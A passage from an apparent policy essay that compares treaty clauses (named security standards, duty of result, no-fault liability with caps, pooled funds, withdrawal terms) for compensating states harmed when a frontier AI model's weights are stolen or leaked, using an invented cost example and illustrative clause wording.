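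The draft would hinder some uses of a stolen model, because a thief would need chips in a monitored facility to run it on a large scale. But it allows groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside those facilities. Their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model of about a trillion weights at one byte each. The thief could also retrain the model on these chips for about a week before reaching the amount of computation that states must report. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

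The draft would also create new holders of weights. A state must report a medium-sized training run to the coalition's technical body before the run begins, and must hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished one. Inspectors may not remove data from the site, and the body must maintain "robust security practices", which the draft does not define. The body must also pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. If that includes the copies, the body, the United States and China could each hold a model trained in a third country. B would then have to find out which holder leaked the weights, and the body might be responsible rather than any state.

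*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that comes closer to imposing a security duty. Developers of models above a training-compute threshold would undergo security audits, which accredited private firms could carry out. States would be ultimately responsible for enforcing the treaty. But the recommendations do not specify the level of security needed to pass an audit, and they contain no clause on leaks, liability or compensation. B could complain if A had held no audit, but if an auditor had approved weak security, B would have little in the text to rely on.

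A later paper, Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 mechanisms that could help states check that others are obeying limits on AI research. One is to stop the spread of models that could automate the forbidden research. For this, Scher suggests rules on releasing weights and better company security, though he expects that such security would probably not withstand a well-resourced state. The paper does not discuss compensation. Some of its other mechanisms would suit a duty to secure weights well, such as rewards for whistleblowers and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

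Any treaty would also need rules on withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term for limits on AI development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He also assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

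Four months is short compared with how long a leaked model remains usable. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen, but A could argue that it owed nothing for attacks that took place after it left. A treaty could rule out this argument by tying liability to the date of the leak, as the Vienna Convention tied its 20-year limit to the date of the theft.

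### Four possible clauses

A treaty could specify a security standard, make the leak itself a breach, require payment without a breach or set up a fund. The table compares these clauses using the earlier invented case, in which the chance of a theft was 40% under lax supervision and 10% under diligent supervision, and a theft led to $600 million of damage in B. It assumes that every theft is discovered and that a tribunal awards full compensation once causation is probable. Under every clause, B must also prove its losses and that the leaked model caused them.

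| Clause | What else B must prove | A's average cost if lax | A's average cost if diligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named security standard | A did not require or check the standard, and this probably allowed the theft | $240 million | Nothing |
| Duty of result | The weights leaked from A | $240 million | $60 million |
| Liability without fault | The weights leaked from A | $240 million | $60 million |
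| Fund with equal contributions | The weights were covered by the treaty | A's contribution | A's contribution |

### A named security standard

A named standard would spare a tribunal from deciding what a careful government would have done. State A would have good reason to meet the standard but none to exceed it, so if the standard became outdated, A would be safe from claims even though the weights were exposed. The superintelligence draft allows the head of its technical body to change some limits immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, after which the leading states must approve the change. A security annex could allow its standard to be updated in the same way.

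A state that has met the standard can admit a leak at little cost, while a state that has neglected it has every reason to keep quiet. The clause should therefore make silence a separate breach. It might read as follows (the wording is the author's own illustration):

> 1. Each Party shall require every holder of covered weights under its jurisdiction to meet the security standard in Annex A, and shall inspect each holder at least once a year.
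> 2. A Party that has reasonable grounds to believe that covered weights have leaked shall notify the other Parties within 72 hours.
> 3. In a dispute about a leak, a Party that does not produce its inspection reports shall be presumed to have breached paragraph 1.

The third paragraph would address one of B's main difficulties, which is that A holds the evidence. It is also a likely reason for states to refuse the treaty. The United States might not want to show a tribunal, and possibly China, how its developers store their best models. Both could also object to the security level, whether the annex chose RAND's SL3 or the still unachieved SL5. A government that favours publishing weights may see little point in either level. Even so, this is the clause such states could accept most easily, because they control whether they comply.

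### A duty of result

Under a duty of result, the leak alone would let B demand guarantees against repetition or take countermeasures, and B could claim compensation for any damage. A would gain from every further reduction in the risk of theft. In the example, it would be worth A spending up to $180 million to move from lax to diligent supervision.

A might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force makes performance materially impossible. An attack by a leading intelligence service could qualify, though B would reply that A had accepted this risk by signing. The clause should specify in advance whether such an attack excuses the state.

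This design discourages disclosure more than any other, because reporting a leak would mean admitting a breach. Leading states also have a strong objection to it, because State C could steal A's weights, pass them on and leave A in breach towards every other party, even though A had done all it could.

### Liability without fault

The 1972 space rule would require A to pay the same amounts without treating it as a wrongdoer. Admitting the leak would then be less embarrassing but just as expensive. Suppose B has a one-in-three chance of tracing the leak if A says nothing. A would pay $200 million on average if it stayed silent and $600 million if it disclosed the leak, or somewhat less if its warning prevented some of the damage.

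One solution is a ceiling that A loses if it conceals the leak. With a ceiling of $150 million, disclosure becomes cheaper than silence. But the same ceiling cuts the average cost of lax supervision to $60 million and of diligent supervision to $15 million, so diligence would save A only $45 million instead of $180 million. For weights this seems a price worth paying, because an early warning protects hospitals that money cannot help afterwards, and a security standard elsewhere in the treaty could restore some of the pressure. Such a clause might read (again the author's own illustration):

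> 1. The Party under whose jurisdiction covered weights were held when they leaked shall compensate any other Party for death, injury, loss of property and reasonable protective costs that result from the leak, whether or not it exercised due diligence.
> 2. Compensation shall not exceed [amount] per leak. This limit does not apply if the Party knew of the leak and did not notify the other Parties within 72 hours.
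> 3. Paragraph 1 applies to damage suffered within [ten] years of the leak, even if the Party has since withdrawn from this treaty.

The Soviet Union and the United States both accepted absolute liability for satellites, whose debris rarely fell, did local damage, and could land in either country. Criminals could use a leaked model in dozens of countries at once, and the United States and China would host most of the developers. Under a treaty on weights, those two states would be agreeing to compensate the rest of the world, and would receive little protection they could not get by improving security at home. They would probably insist on a low cap on compensation and on excluding financial losses, which would leave B's banks without a remedy.

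### An insured or pooled fund

A fund could pay B even if nobody knew where the weights had come from. If several developers had lost similar models, B would only have to show that the attackers had used one of them. That would avoid a dispute like the one over the origin of Khan's centrifuges.

Tran considers pooled compensation for cross-border AI harm in general, but deliberately does not design an institution. She suggests layering strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and shared international risk, as the nuclear industry does. She also points to the international schemes that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts.

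She sees serious objections. Public money could cover the losses of an industry that keeps its profits, and high insurance requirements could shut out poorer countries. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. It may also be impossible to choose one responsible firm among the many that build, adapt and use a model.

The last objection is weaker for leaks than for AI harm in general. A leak has an identifiable starting point, and the treaty could channel liability to the developer even when a customer lost the copy, as the nuclear conventions often do when material escapes in transit. Germany and Austria objected to nuclear channelling because it spared other negligent parties. Channelling would likewise spare a cloud company whose poor security let the thief in, unless the developer could recover the money from it.

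If contributions were equal, A would have no financial reason to supervise its developers, since it would pay the same whether or not it did. Raising contributions after a poor audit would give it one. This would also give firms a reason to hide small leaks, though the fund could reduce that incentive by covering only leaks that the firm reports promptly. Apart from this problem, a fund discourages disclosure less than the other designs because contributors share the bill.

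Private insurers may not cover the most serious thefts. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. Governments would have to cover what insurers exclude, and those with the largest AI industries would presumably pay the most. These governments also need the bargain less than they did with nuclear power. According to Tran, American firms were reluctant to build reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. AI developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars without any such protection, so they would value a cap on their liability only if they expected large claims without it.
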